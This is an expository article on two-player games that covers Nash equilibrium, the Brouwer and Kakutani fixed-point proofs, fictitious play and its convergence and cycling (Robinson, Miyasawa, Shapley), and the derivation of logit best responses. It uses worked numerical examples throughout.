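# Uniqueness and stability of equilibrium in two-player games with logit best responses and fictitious play

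## Two-player games, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others decide. In the simplest case, two players each choose an action at the same time, without a binding agreement, and the two choices determine each player's payoff. When players repeat a game, they can learn from past play. In fictitious play, a learning model from 1951, each player uses the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a forecast and picks the action with the highest expected payoff against it. A softened version uses a logit best response (also called softmax) instead, which gives better actions a higher probability but chooses none with certainty. Two mixes of actions that are logit best responses to each other form a logit equilibrium.

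A logit equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's mixed strategy is a best response to the other's. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) relate the two in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, describing the rest points of smoothed learning as Nash equilibria of a game with perturbed payoffs. These points generally only approximate Nash equilibria of the original game, and the approximation improves as the smoothing shrinks.

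### Payoffs, mixed strategies and best responses

Suppose player 1 has n actions and player 2 has m. The matrix A holds player 1's payoffs, with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's. The matrix B holds player 2's payoffs, with a row for each of player 2's actions and a column for each of player 1's. Hofbauer and Hopkins also use this layout.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. Player 1's mixed strategy is x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and player 2's is y = (y₁, …, yₘ), where the entries of each vector are nonnegative and sum to 1. A player's mixed strategies form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action and is a corner of the simplex.

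Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give two interpretations of these probabilities. In the first, a player really does randomise, like an inspector who audits at random or a poker player who sometimes bluffs. In the second, x describes a population whose members take turns in player 1's role, and x₁ is the share of them who choose the first action. In models of learning, x can also record how often player 1 has chosen each action. If player 1 has chosen the first of two actions in 30% of the rounds so far, then x = (0.3, 0.7).

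If player 2 plays the mixed strategy y, player 1's expected payoff from each action is the corresponding entry of the vector Ay. Player 1's expected payoff from the mixed strategy x is the average of these entries weighted by x, or x·Ay. Similarly, player 2's expected payoff from each action against x is the corresponding entry of Bx, and the expected payoff from playing y is y·Bx.

A best response to y is any x that maximizes x·Ay. Since x·Ay is an average of the entries of Ay weighted by x, it is largest exactly when x puts all its weight on the largest entries. So when one action is strictly better than the rest, it is the only best response. When two actions tie for best, each is a best response, and so is every mixture of the two.

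A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (x, y) in which each is a best response to the other. This holds exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is among that player's best actions against the other's strategy, a condition that Nash (1951) gave in *Non-Cooperative Games* and that is easier to check. Holt and Roth describe an equilibrium as a pair of strategies that neither player would want to reconsider if both announced their strategies at once.

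### Three small games

Three games in which each player has two actions serve as examples throughout. In such a game one number describes a strategy, so x and y also stand for the probabilities that players 1 and 2 give to their first actions. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| Actions of player 1 and player 2 | Matching pennies | Unequal matching pennies | Coordination game |
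|---|---|---|---|
| first, first | 1, −1 | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |
| first, second | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| second, first | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| second, second | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Nash equilibria (x, y) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.1) | (1, 1), (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) |

In matching pennies, player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if their actions match and loses one if they differ. The payoffs in each cell sum to zero, so the game is zero-sum. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would gain by switching. If player 2 plays the first action with probability y, player 1's first action has expected payoff 2y − 1 and the second has 1 − 2y, so player 1 is willing to mix only at y = 0.5. The same calculation for player 2 gives x = 0.5.

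Unequal matching pennies raises player 1's reward for matching on the first action to 9. Player 1's two actions then pay 9y and 1 − y, which are equal at y = 0.1. Player 2's actions pay 1 − x and x, which are equal at x = 0.5, so the only Nash equilibrium is x = 0.5, y = 0.1. This is one of the games that Jack Ochs tested in the laboratory in 1995, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) use it in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* to explain a counterintuitive property of mixed equilibria, that a player's own payoffs do not affect that player's equilibrium mix. If the large payoff is X, player 2's equilibrium probability is y = 1/(X + 1), which falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1 as X rises from 1 to 4 to 9. Player 1's stays at 0.5 because player 1's mix has to keep player 2 indifferent and player 2's payoffs have not changed. Smoothed responses restore an effect of the player's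 own payoffs.

In the coordination game both players get 1 if they match and nothing if they do not. Both playing the first action is an equilibrium, and so is both playing the second. A third equilibrium has both players flipping a fair coin, and it is worth only 0.5 to each of them. Nash printed a harsher version of this game among his examples, with a payoff of −10 for a mismatch, and found the same three equilibria. They had to be the same. His payoffs are 11 times those in the table, minus 10, and neither multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number nor adding a constant to them alters which action is best. (Logit responses are less forgiving: they ignore the constant but sharpen when the payoffs grow.)

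The difference between the games is easy to see when both players' best responses are plotted in a square, with y along the bottom and x up the side. In unequal matching pennies, player 1's graph runs along the bottom edge until y = 0.1, goes straight up, and continues along the top edge. Player 2's graph follows the right-hand edge for x below 0.5, crosses the square horizontally at x = 0.5, and follows the left-hand edge above that. The two graphs cross once, at the equilibrium. In the coordination game, both graphs climb from the bottom left corner to the top right and meet at those two corners and in the centre.

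### Fixed points and the existence of equilibrium

An equilibrium is a fixed point of the best-response map, meaning a pair of strategies that the map sends to itself. The standard tool for proving that a fixed point exists is a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910. Let K be a non-empty, convex and compact set in a finite-dimensional space. Then every continuous map f from K to itself has at least one fixed point, a point p in K with f(p) = p. Continuous means that f has no jumps, convex means that K contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and compact here means that K is bounded and includes its edges.

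In one dimension, the theorem can be seen from a graph. Let f be a continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal y = x, because f(0) ≥ 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) ≤ 1. Since the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so f(p) = p for some p in [0, 1].

None of the conditions can be dropped. On the interval from 0 to 1, the map that sends every number below 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0 is discontinuous and has no fixed point. A circle without its interior is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it. If the interval's two endpoints are removed, the map that sends p to (p + 1)/2 has no fixed point, because the only solution of p = (p + 1)/2 is 1, which is no longer in the set.

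The pairs (x, y) of mixed strategies form a convex, compact set, which is the unit square for two-action games. Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to the best-response rule because the rule is not a continuous function. In matching pennies, for example, player 1's best response jumps from 0 to 1 as y passes 0.5, and every x is a best response when y = 0.5.

Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, removed the obstacle by letting a map assign a set of points to each point. His theorem requires each of these sets to be non-empty, closed and convex, and the graph of the map to be closed, so that limits of points on the graph are also on it. Under those conditions, some point belongs to its own set. To prove this, he cut the domain, a simplex, into small simplices, chose one point from the set attached to each corner, and interpolated linearly between corners.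 This gives an ordinary continuous map, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. As the pieces get smaller, some of these fixed points converge to a limit, which lies in its own set because the graph is closed and the sets are convex. In the one-dimensional picture, a vertical bar now fills the jump in the graph, and the diagonal must cross it. If the set at the jump held only the two ends of the bar, it would not be convex, and the diagonal could pass between them. Kakutani wanted to simplify results of John von Neumann, including the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, by which the most that player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1.

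*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) applies this theorem to games of any kind in a proof of about a page. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that "counter" it, meaning those in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies in the original combination. Mixtures of best responses are best responses, so these sets are convex. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so the graph of this mapping is closed. By Kakutani's theorem, some combination then counters itself, which makes it an equilibrium. Nash thanked the mathematician David Gale for suggesting this approach.

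A year later Nash replaced the set-valued map with an ordinary one of his own design and needed only Brouwer. For two players it works as follows. Compute how much player 1 would gain by moving from the current mix x to each pure action i, and count losses as zero:

gᵢ = max(0, (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay)

Then add the gains to the probabilities and divide so that they again sum to 1:

new xᵢ = (xᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + … + gₙ)

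Player 2's probabilities are updated in the same way. This map is continuous, because the denominator is never below 1. Every equilibrium is a fixed point, because neither player can gain by switching and so every g is zero. Conversely, every fixed point is an equilibrium. Among the actions that player 1 uses, at least one pays no more than the average, so its gain is zero and its numerator is just its current probability. At a fixed point that probability stays the same, so the denominator must be 1 and all the gains must be zero. In matching pennies at x = y = 0.8, for example, player 1 wins 0.36 a round on average and could gain 0.24 by always playing the first action. Player 2 loses 0.36 and could gain 0.96 by always playing the second. The map takes this pair to about x = 0.84, y = 0.41, but it leaves x = y = 0.5 unchanged.

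Logit best responses make such workarounds unnecessary because they are already single-valued and continuous. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that, just as a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of best responses, a quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of smoothed best responses. Logit equilibrium is a type of quantal response equilibrium.

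### Existence, uniqueness and learning

Proving that an equilibrium exists does not show whether it is unique or whether players who start elsewhere will reach it. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not determine how many there are. On the interval from 0 to 1, the map that sends p to p² has two fixed points, and the identity map has infinitely many.

The number of equilibria in a game matters in practice. In the coordination game, if player 1 plays the first action expecting one equilibrium and player 2 plays the second expecting another, both get nothing. Nash called a game solvable if replacing a player's strategy in one equilibrium with that player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are always solvable in this sense, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game. The coordination game is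 not solvable in this sense.

Whether players reach an equilibrium depends on how they adjust their behaviour, which the definition does not specify. Holt and Roth distinguish several uses of the concept. As advice to both players, or as an agreement that needs no enforcement, an equilibrium only has to be a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. As a prediction, it is a potential resting place for people who keep changing their behaviour in search of better results, so it also matters whether small disturbances die out. Nash gave an equilibrium that fails this requirement as an example of instability. In his game, both players get 1 if both choose the first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose the first action, switching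 to it is strictly better.

In January 1950, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two people play the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player did better by defecting, whatever the other did, but both would earn more if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, yet Holt and Roth report that players in this experiment and many later ones often cooperated. According to the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues, Nash replied in a letter many years later that a theory of a single play might not apply to more than a hundred plays with the same partner. His objection is also relevant to models of learning, since players in fictitious play respond to the past without trying to influence the opponent's next choice.

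### Testing a rest point with the Jacobian

Calculus can often show whether small disturbances die out. Suppose a pair of numbers (u, v) becomes F(u, v) in the next round, and F has a fixed point. The Jacobian J is the two-by-two matrix of partial derivatives of F at that point, which measure how strongly the new u and the new v each respond to the old u and the old v. A small deviation d from the fixed point becomes approximately Jd one round later.

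What repeated multiplication by J does to a deviation depends on its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a number μ for which J simply multiplies some deviation by μ. If the rows of J are (a, b) and (c, d), the eigenvalues solve

μ² − (a + d)μ + (ad − bc) = 0.

The solutions may be a complex pair p ± qi, where i² = −1. The deviation then rotates around the fixed point while it grows or shrinks, and the factor per round is the absolute value √(p² + q²).

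In discrete time, where play moves in rounds, the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1 and unstable if any has an absolute value above 1. Stable means that play starting close enough to the point stays close and converges to it. In continuous time, a differential equation gives the rates of change of u and v, and the Jacobian contains the derivatives of those rates. The rest point is then stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive real part. The test is inconclusive if the largest absolute value is exactly 1 in discrete time, or if the largest real part is exactly 0 in continuous time. Both tests apply only to play that starts near the rest point.

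The same fixed point can be unstable when players move all the way to their targets each round and stable when they drift smoothly towards them. Let u and v be deviations from a fixed point at zero, and let the map send u to 2v and v to −2u. The eigenvalues are ±2i, with absolute value 2, so the point is unstable in discrete time. A start at (0.1, 0) leads to (0, −0.2), then (−0.4, 0), then (0, 0.8). If u and v instead drift smoothly towards the same targets, u changes at the rate 2v − u and v at the rate −2u − v. For any map, this change subtracts 1 from each eigenvalue, which here gives −1 ± 2i. The real parts are negative, so the point is stable, and a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.037 after one unit of time. Between the two extremes, players may close only a fraction η of the gap in each round, which turns an eigenvalue μ into 1 − η + ημ. For μ = ±2i the squared absolute value is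 1 − 2η + 5η², so the pair converges to the fixed point exactly when η is below 0.4.

Nash's 1951 map proves that an equilibrium exists, but as a learning procedure it fails even in matching pennies, the simplest game with a mixed equilibrium. If a and b are the deviations of x and y from 0.5, then near the equilibrium the map sends a to a + b and b to b − a, to a first approximation. The eigenvalues are 1 ± i, with absolute value √2, or about 1.41. Because this exceeds 1, players who followed Nash's formula round after round would spiral outwards, away from the game's only equilibrium.

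Games with more actions need more numbers, n − 1 for player 1 and m − 1 for player 2, and so a larger Jacobian, but the rules are the same. Exact best responses are constant near a corner of the coordination game where both players match, so their derivatives are zero and the corner is stable. At a mixed equilibrium, exact best responses jump, so they have no derivative there and the Jacobian is undefined.

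## Fictitious play with exact best responses, from 1951

In matching pennies, two players who always best-respond to each other's latest move cycle through the four cells forever, because an exact best response switches abruptly from one action to the other at the mixed equilibrium. In fictitious play, which George W. Brown described in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published in 1951, each player instead best-responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. A new move shifts a long average only slightly, so the average may settle even if the moves do not.

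### Brown's procedure

Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action. The first moves are arbitrary. In every later round player 1 divides the counts by the number of rounds so far, treats the resulting frequencies y as player 2's mixed strategy, and plays an action with the highest entry of Ay. Player 2 does the same with x and Bx. Both then add the new moves to their counts. These frequencies are the players' beliefs. If a(t+1) is player 1's move in round t+1, written as a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere, then

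x(t+1) = x(t) + (a(t+1) − x(t)) / (t+1).

The step size is therefore 1/(t+1), which is a half in round 2 and a hundredth in round 100.

In Brown's version, the players take turns, so player 2 already counts player 1's newest move when choosing. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, brought this detail back to attention. Brown mentioned simultaneous moves only as a minor variant, but nearly all later work uses them, and so do the examples below.

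The table shows a game of matching pennies in which player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. Both players start with the first action, and a player who is indifferent keeps the previous action.

| Round | Player 2's past share of the first action | Player 1's past share of the first action | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | first | first | 1 |
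| 2 | 1/1 | 1/1 | first | second | −1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/2 | first | second | −1 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3/3 | second | second | 1 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 3/4 | second | second | 1 |
| 6 | 1/5 | 3/5 | second | second | 1 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 3/6 | second | second | 1 |
| 8 | 1/7 | 3/7 | second | first | −1 |

Player 2 switches in round 2 and player 1 in round 4. Player 2 keeps responding to player 1's earlier first actions, and so loses every round from round 4 through round 7. Play continues in runs, stretches of rounds in which neither player switches, which last 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 rounds and so on. From the second run on, each is only two rounds longer than the last, so the latest run makes up a shrinking share of the history. The frequencies swing around 0.5 by about 1/√t after t rounds, which is 0.18 after 31 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

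### Zero-sum games

*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proves that fictitious play solves every two-player zero-sum game, with simultaneous or alternating moves and any rule for ties. After t rounds, let V be the most player 1 could have earned in total by playing a single action against all of player 2's past moves, and let U be the least player 2 could have paid in total by playing a single action against all of player 1's past moves. The value v of the game, which is player 1's equilibrium payoff, always lies between U/t and V/t. The duality gap, (V − U)/t, is the sum of what the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's frequencies, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Robinson's theorem is that U/t and V/t both converge to v.

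Robinson proves the theorem by induction on the size of the payoff matrix. With one action each, V equals U. For a larger game, the induction assumes that the theorem holds for every game left after deleting rows or columns. Then for any small ε there is a block length T such that, in all of those smaller games, V − U grows by less than εT/2 over T rounds. Robinson divides the history of the full game into blocks of T rounds. If some action is never a best response during a block, the players move as they would in the smaller game without it, and V − U grows by less than εT/2. The smaller game then starts from whatever totals have built up, so Robinson proves the theorem for arbitrary starting totals. If every action is a best response at some moment in the block, no action's total can lag far behind the others. Each total changes by at most a per round, where a is the largest payoff in absolute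 value, and Robinson deduces that V − U is at most 4aT at the end of such a block. After the last block of this kind, V − U grows by less than ε/2 per round, so it is below εt once t exceeds 8aT/ε.

In 1958 Shapiro derived a weak guarantee of speed from the induction. If the players have m and n actions, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t to the power −1/(m + n − 2), or a power of −1/18 when each player has ten actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, the rate in matching pennies. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this in 2014 for the case where an adversary breaks ties, and *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted it for games without ties. Wang's game has ten actions per player, made up of three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors and one action that both players use only in the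 first round. In rock-paper-scissors alone, V grows like √t. In Wang's game, play moves from copy to copy, and play in each copy undoes progress made in the others, so the gap shrinks only like t to the power −1/3.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single polynomial rate of convergence holds for all zero-sum games. For every integer k ≥ 2, they construct a zero-sum game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t to the power −1/k, with no ties after a prescribed first move. At k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes about a hundred million times as many rounds. Fictitious play still converges in Robinson's sense, but it can be useless for computing equilibria.

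### Convergence to a set and convergence to a point

Because the gap is continuous and is zero only at equilibria, the frequencies in a zero-sum game approach the set of equilibria. They converge to a point if the equilibrium is unique, as in matching pennies, but otherwise they may keep moving within the set. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, identifies a class of games in which they must keep moving. In these games, neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats whatever the opponent does. Player 1's equilibrium strategies all use every one of player 1's actions, and together they fill a region of positive measure, such as an interval if there are two actions or an area of the triangle if there are three. If player 1's frequencies start outside that region, as they always do when there is no earlier record,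 they never converge to a point, however the players break ties.

In Moon's smallest example, player 2 pays 1 if the two actions match and nothing if they differ, but can instead choose a safe third action and pay 1/4 whatever player 1 does. If player 1 uses the first action with frequency x, player 2's expected payments for the three actions are x, 1 − x and 1/4. The safe action is best whenever x lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so every x in that interval is an equilibrium strategy for player 1, while player 2's only equilibrium strategy is the safe action.

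Suppose player 1 starts with the first action, player 2 starts with the safe one, and ties go to the previous action. Player 1's frequency x is 0.17 after 12 rounds, 0.78 after 45, 0.24 after 145 and 0.75 after 445. While x is inside the interval, player 2 plays safe, which adds 1/4 to both of player 1's totals and leaves their order unchanged. Player 1 therefore repeats one action until x leaves the interval at the far end. Player 2 then plays another action for a few rounds, player 1's other total becomes larger, and x reverses direction.

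This inertia rules out every limit in the interior of the region. It could fail only if player 1's totals were ever all exactly equal while x was in the region, and Moon proves that this never happens when x starts outside it.

The boundary needs a separate argument. Suppose the frequencies did converge to a boundary point. Each of player 1's actions has a positive share there, so player 1 has to return to each of them within stretches of time proportional to the time already elapsed. Player 1 plays an action only when its total is the highest, and only player 2's departures from the safe action change the ranking. No mixture of these departures can give all of player 1's actions the same payoff, because such a mixture would be a second equilibrium strategy for player 2. The gap between the highest and lowest totals is therefore at least proportional to the number of departures so far, and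 bringing the lowest action back to the top takes at least d times that number of new departures, for some constant d > 0. If each stretch multiplies the elapsed time by at most 1 + d/2 while the number of departures grows by a factor of at least 1 + d, there would eventually be more departures than rounds, which is impossible.

The example is consistent with Robinson's theorem, because the distance from x to the interval and the duality gap both shrink to zero, but x never converges to a single point in the interval. The title of Moon's paper is broader than its theorem, since payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely give a unique equilibrium, and fictitious play then converges to it. His conditions require a column of the payoff matrix whose entries all equal the value of the game, which is rare in general but natural wherever a player can opt out for a fixed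 payoff. In a game that meets these conditions, players can't tell that they have reached equilibrium by waiting for their own frequencies to stop moving, because the frequencies never do.

### Games with two actions each

K. Miyasawa proved in 1961 that beliefs also converge to equilibrium in two-by-two games that are not zero-sum. Metrick and Polak (1994), in *Fictitious Play in 2 x 2 Games*, later gave a shorter proof that uses only the geometry of best responses. In the square of beliefs, one line marks the y that makes player 1 indifferent and another marks the x that makes player 2 indifferent. If a player has a dominant action, one line is missing, that player always plays the dominant action, and the other soon settles on the best reply. Otherwise the lines divide the square into four rectangles, and in each of them beliefs move straight toward one corner of the square.

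In a coordination game, beliefs in two of the rectangles move toward a corner of the same rectangle, so they stay there and converge to a pure equilibrium. Beliefs in the other two rectangles either cross one line before the other, which puts them in one of the first two rectangles, or keep jumping over both lines at once. In the second case, they converge to the mixed equilibrium because the jumps get shorter as the step size falls.

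Games like unequal matching pennies reduce to Robinson's case. In unequal matching pennies, the advantage of the first action over the second is 10y − 1 for player 1 and 1 − 2x for player 2. In the zero-sum game where player 1 receives 10(x − 0.5)(y − 0.1), the advantages are 10y − 1 and 5 − 10x. Player 2's advantage is five times as large but has the same sign, so the best responses are the same in both games. Fictitious play therefore takes the same path in both and converges to x = 0.5, y = 0.1.

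Miyasawa assumed a particular rule for breaking ties, and Monderer and Sela found a two-by-two game in which beliefs fail to converge under another rule. Their game is degenerate, meaning that a player is indifferent between two actions against some pure action of the opponent. The rule does not matter in nondegenerate games, and Berger extended the convergence result to nondegenerate games in which one player has two actions and the other any number.

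### Shapley's cycle

With three actions each, convergence can fail. The game that Lloyd Shapley, also of RAND, published in 1964 becomes, after renumbering the actions,

A = B = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0],

where semicolons separate rows. Player 1's expected payoffs are (y₂, y₃, y₁) and player 2's are (x₂, x₃, x₁). Each player scores 1 by choosing the action just before the opponent's in the circular order 1, 2, 3, 1, and 0 otherwise. In Shapley's own numbering, as van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, put it, one player wants to copy the other, who wants to stay one step ahead.

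The only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for both players. If player 2 never used action 2 in some equilibrium, player 1's action 1 would earn nothing while another action earned something, so player 1 would not use it. Player 2's action 3 would then earn nothing and go unused, followed by player 1's action 2 and player 2's action 1, which would leave player 2 with no action. The same argument applies to any other unused action, so both players use all three. Player 1's actions must therefore earn the same, which requires y₁ = y₂ = y₃, and the same reasoning gives x₁ = x₂ = x₃.

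Let player 1 start with action 2 and player 2 with action 3, and let indifferent players keep their previous action.

| Actions of player 1 and player 2 | Rounds | Length of run | Player 1's counts at the end | Player 2's counts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2, 1 | 2–3 | 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 3, 1 | 4–7 | 4 | 0, 3, 4 | 6, 0, 1 |
| 3, 2 | 8–14 | 7 | 0, 3, 11 | 6, 7, 1 |
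| 1, 2 | 15–26 | 12 | 12, 3, 11 | 6, 19, 1 |
| 1, 3 | 27–45 | 19 | 31, 3, 11 | 6, 19, 20 |
| 2, 3 | 46–74 | 29 | 31, 32, 11 | 6, 19, 49 |
| 2, 1 | 75–118 | 44 | 31, 76, 11 | 50, 19, 49 |
| 3, 1 | 119–184 | 66 | 31, 76, 77 | 116, 19, 49 |

The pairs repeat every six runs. From the fifth run on, each run's length is the sum of the previous run and the run three back, plus 3 rounds, as in 66 = 44 + 19 + 3. If the lengths grow by a factor θ per run, then θ³ = θ² + 1, which gives Shapley's θ of about 1.466. Over six runs the lengths grow by a factor of θ⁶, or nearly 10. The latest run always makes up about a third of the history, whereas in matching pennies its share becomes negligible. Beliefs therefore never settle, and each action's share keeps swinging between about 0.13 and 0.59. The pair of beliefs approaches a hexagon around the equilibrium.

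Shapley proved this for a class of games, so the cycle does not depend on the payoffs being zeros and ones. Each action in his class has a best, a middle and a worst payoff, a > b > c, arranged in the same circular pattern. While a player is winning, the action they will switch to next falls behind by a − c per round. Once the opponent has moved, it catches up by only a − b per round. Each run must therefore be at least a certain multiple of the length of the one before, and over six runs these multiples have a product greater than 1. The cycle also persists with alternating moves and in continuous time. Foster and Young found in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that fictitious play can also fail in some coordination games, although Shapley thought failure required elements of both coordination and competition.

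### Beliefs that converge and play that does not

If beliefs converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. A player keeps choosing any action that has a positive share in the limit, as a best response to beliefs that approach the limit. Because expected payoffs are continuous, that action is also a best response to the limit itself. The moves themselves can converge only by becoming constant, as Berger points out, and the players are then at a pure equilibrium. If the equilibrium is mixed, the frequencies may approach it while every move remains a pure action that anyone who knows the rule and the history can predict. In round 1,000 of matching pennies, an opponent who had worked out the rule would be certain to win, although the frequencies are close to 0.5.

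The outcome is worse in the coordination game if player 1 starts with the first action and player 2 with the second. Each then best-responds to the other's action, so both switch and fail to coordinate again. If indifferent players stay with their previous action, they continue to switch in the same rounds forever. Both frequencies converge to 0.5, the mixed equilibrium, yet the players earn nothing in any round. In Shapley's game, players who both start with action 1 and choose the lowest-numbered action when indifferent repeat the sequence 1, 3, 2 together. The frequency of each action converges to one third, but neither player ever earns anything.

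Berger uses miscoordination of this kind to argue for Brown's original, alternating order of moves. If player 2 can take player 1's first move into account before choosing, the two coordinate at once. He proves that alternating play ends in a pure equilibrium in every nondegenerate ordinal potential game. In such a game, a single function of the two actions rises whenever either player alone switches to a better action. Every switch in alternating play is such an improvement, so play cannot cycle. The theorem does not apply to games like matching pennies, which have no pure equilibrium.

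Exact best responses are almost always pure, so behaviour in fictitious play cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium even when beliefs do, as Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001) observe in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps addressed this problem in 1993 with smooth fictitious play, in which small random shocks to the payoffs make each player's response a mixed strategy.

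## Logit best responses and why an equilibrium always exists, 1973 to 1995

The payoff shocks that Fudenberg and Kreps added to fictitious play came from work on an older puzzle about mixed equilibria. At a mixed Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff, so the player has no reason to choose the one mix that keeps the opponent indifferent. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, answered this by giving each player a small random payoff shock, which the player sees before choosing but the opponent never sees.

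Suppose each player's payoff from the first action in unequal matching pennies includes a shock, hidden from the opponent, that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −δ and δ. Player 1 chooses the first action whenever 10y − 1 plus the shock is positive, which happens with probability x = 0.5 + (10y − 1)/(2δ). Likewise, player 2 chooses the first action with probability y = 0.5 + (1 − 2x)/(2δ). These two equations have one solution, x = 0.5 + 2δ/(δ² + 5) and y = 0.5 − 2/(δ² + 5), which is about (0.690, 0.119) for δ = 0.5, (0.540, 0.101) for δ = 0.1 and (0.504, 0.100) for δ = 0.01. As the shocks vanish, the solution approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium (0.5, 0.1), even though nobody randomises. Each person almost always has a strictly better action, and play looks mixed only across the population as a whole.

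Statisticians already knew in 1951 how to replace a mixed strategy with private information. According to *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005), Harsanyi's advance was to have private information change the payoffs themselves, so that players strictly prefer the actions they choose. Harsanyi studied the limit as these payoff shocks vanish, whereas logit responses come from shocks of a fixed size with a particular distribution.

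### The logit formula

Player 1's logit best response to y gives action i the probability

pᵢ(y) = exp(β(Ay)ᵢ) / [exp(β(Ay)₁) + … + exp(β(Ay)ₙ)],

and player 2's response q(x) has the same form with Bx in place of Ay. The precision β is a number from zero upwards. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best ones. If a player has two actions and the first pays d more than the second, the first has probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). For d = 1 this is 0.55 at β = 0.2 and 0.88 at β = 2.

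Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose an option in proportion to its strength, so that payoffs of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. As the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues explains, this rule breaks down for negative payoffs and changes when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to both payoffs, for example, changes the probabilities to 11/23 and 12/23. The logit formula avoids both problems by using exponentials. The odds of action i against action j are exp(β((Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ⱼ)), which depend only on the difference in payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe the precision β as having units of inverse payoff. A β of 1 for payoffs in dollars is equivalent to 0.01 for payoffs in cents, so a value of β means little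 unless the payoffs are also reported.

### Two derivations

The first derivation uses random shocks. Let action i have expected payoff aᵢ, and let the player add an independent shock bᵢ and choose the action with the highest total. Each shock falls below b with probability exp(−exp(−βb − γ)). This is an extreme-value distribution, in which Euler's constant γ, about 0.577, makes the average shock zero. Define wᵢ = exp(βaᵢ) and sᵢ = exp(−β(aᵢ + bᵢ) − γ). A higher total means a smaller sᵢ, so the player chooses the action with the smallest sᵢ. Substituting into the distribution shows that sᵢ exceeds a given s with probability exp(−wᵢs). That is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that rings at the constant rate wᵢ. The player's choice therefore amounts to a race between n alarms, and alarm i wins with probability

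∫ wᵢ exp(−wᵢs) · exp(−(w₁ + … + wₙ − wᵢ)s) ds = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where s runs from zero to infinity. This is the logit formula.

The second derivation has no randomness in the payoffs. The player picks a whole mixed strategy p to maximise

p·a + H(p)/β, where H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

H is the entropy of p, which is 0 for a pure strategy and ln(n) for the uniform mix. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the objective, so the derivative aᵢ − (ln pᵢ + 1)/β must be the same for all actions. Therefore ln pᵢ equals βaᵢ plus a constant, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the constant gives the denominator of the logit formula. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. The slope of entropy is infinite where a probability reaches zero, so every action has positive probability at the maximum.

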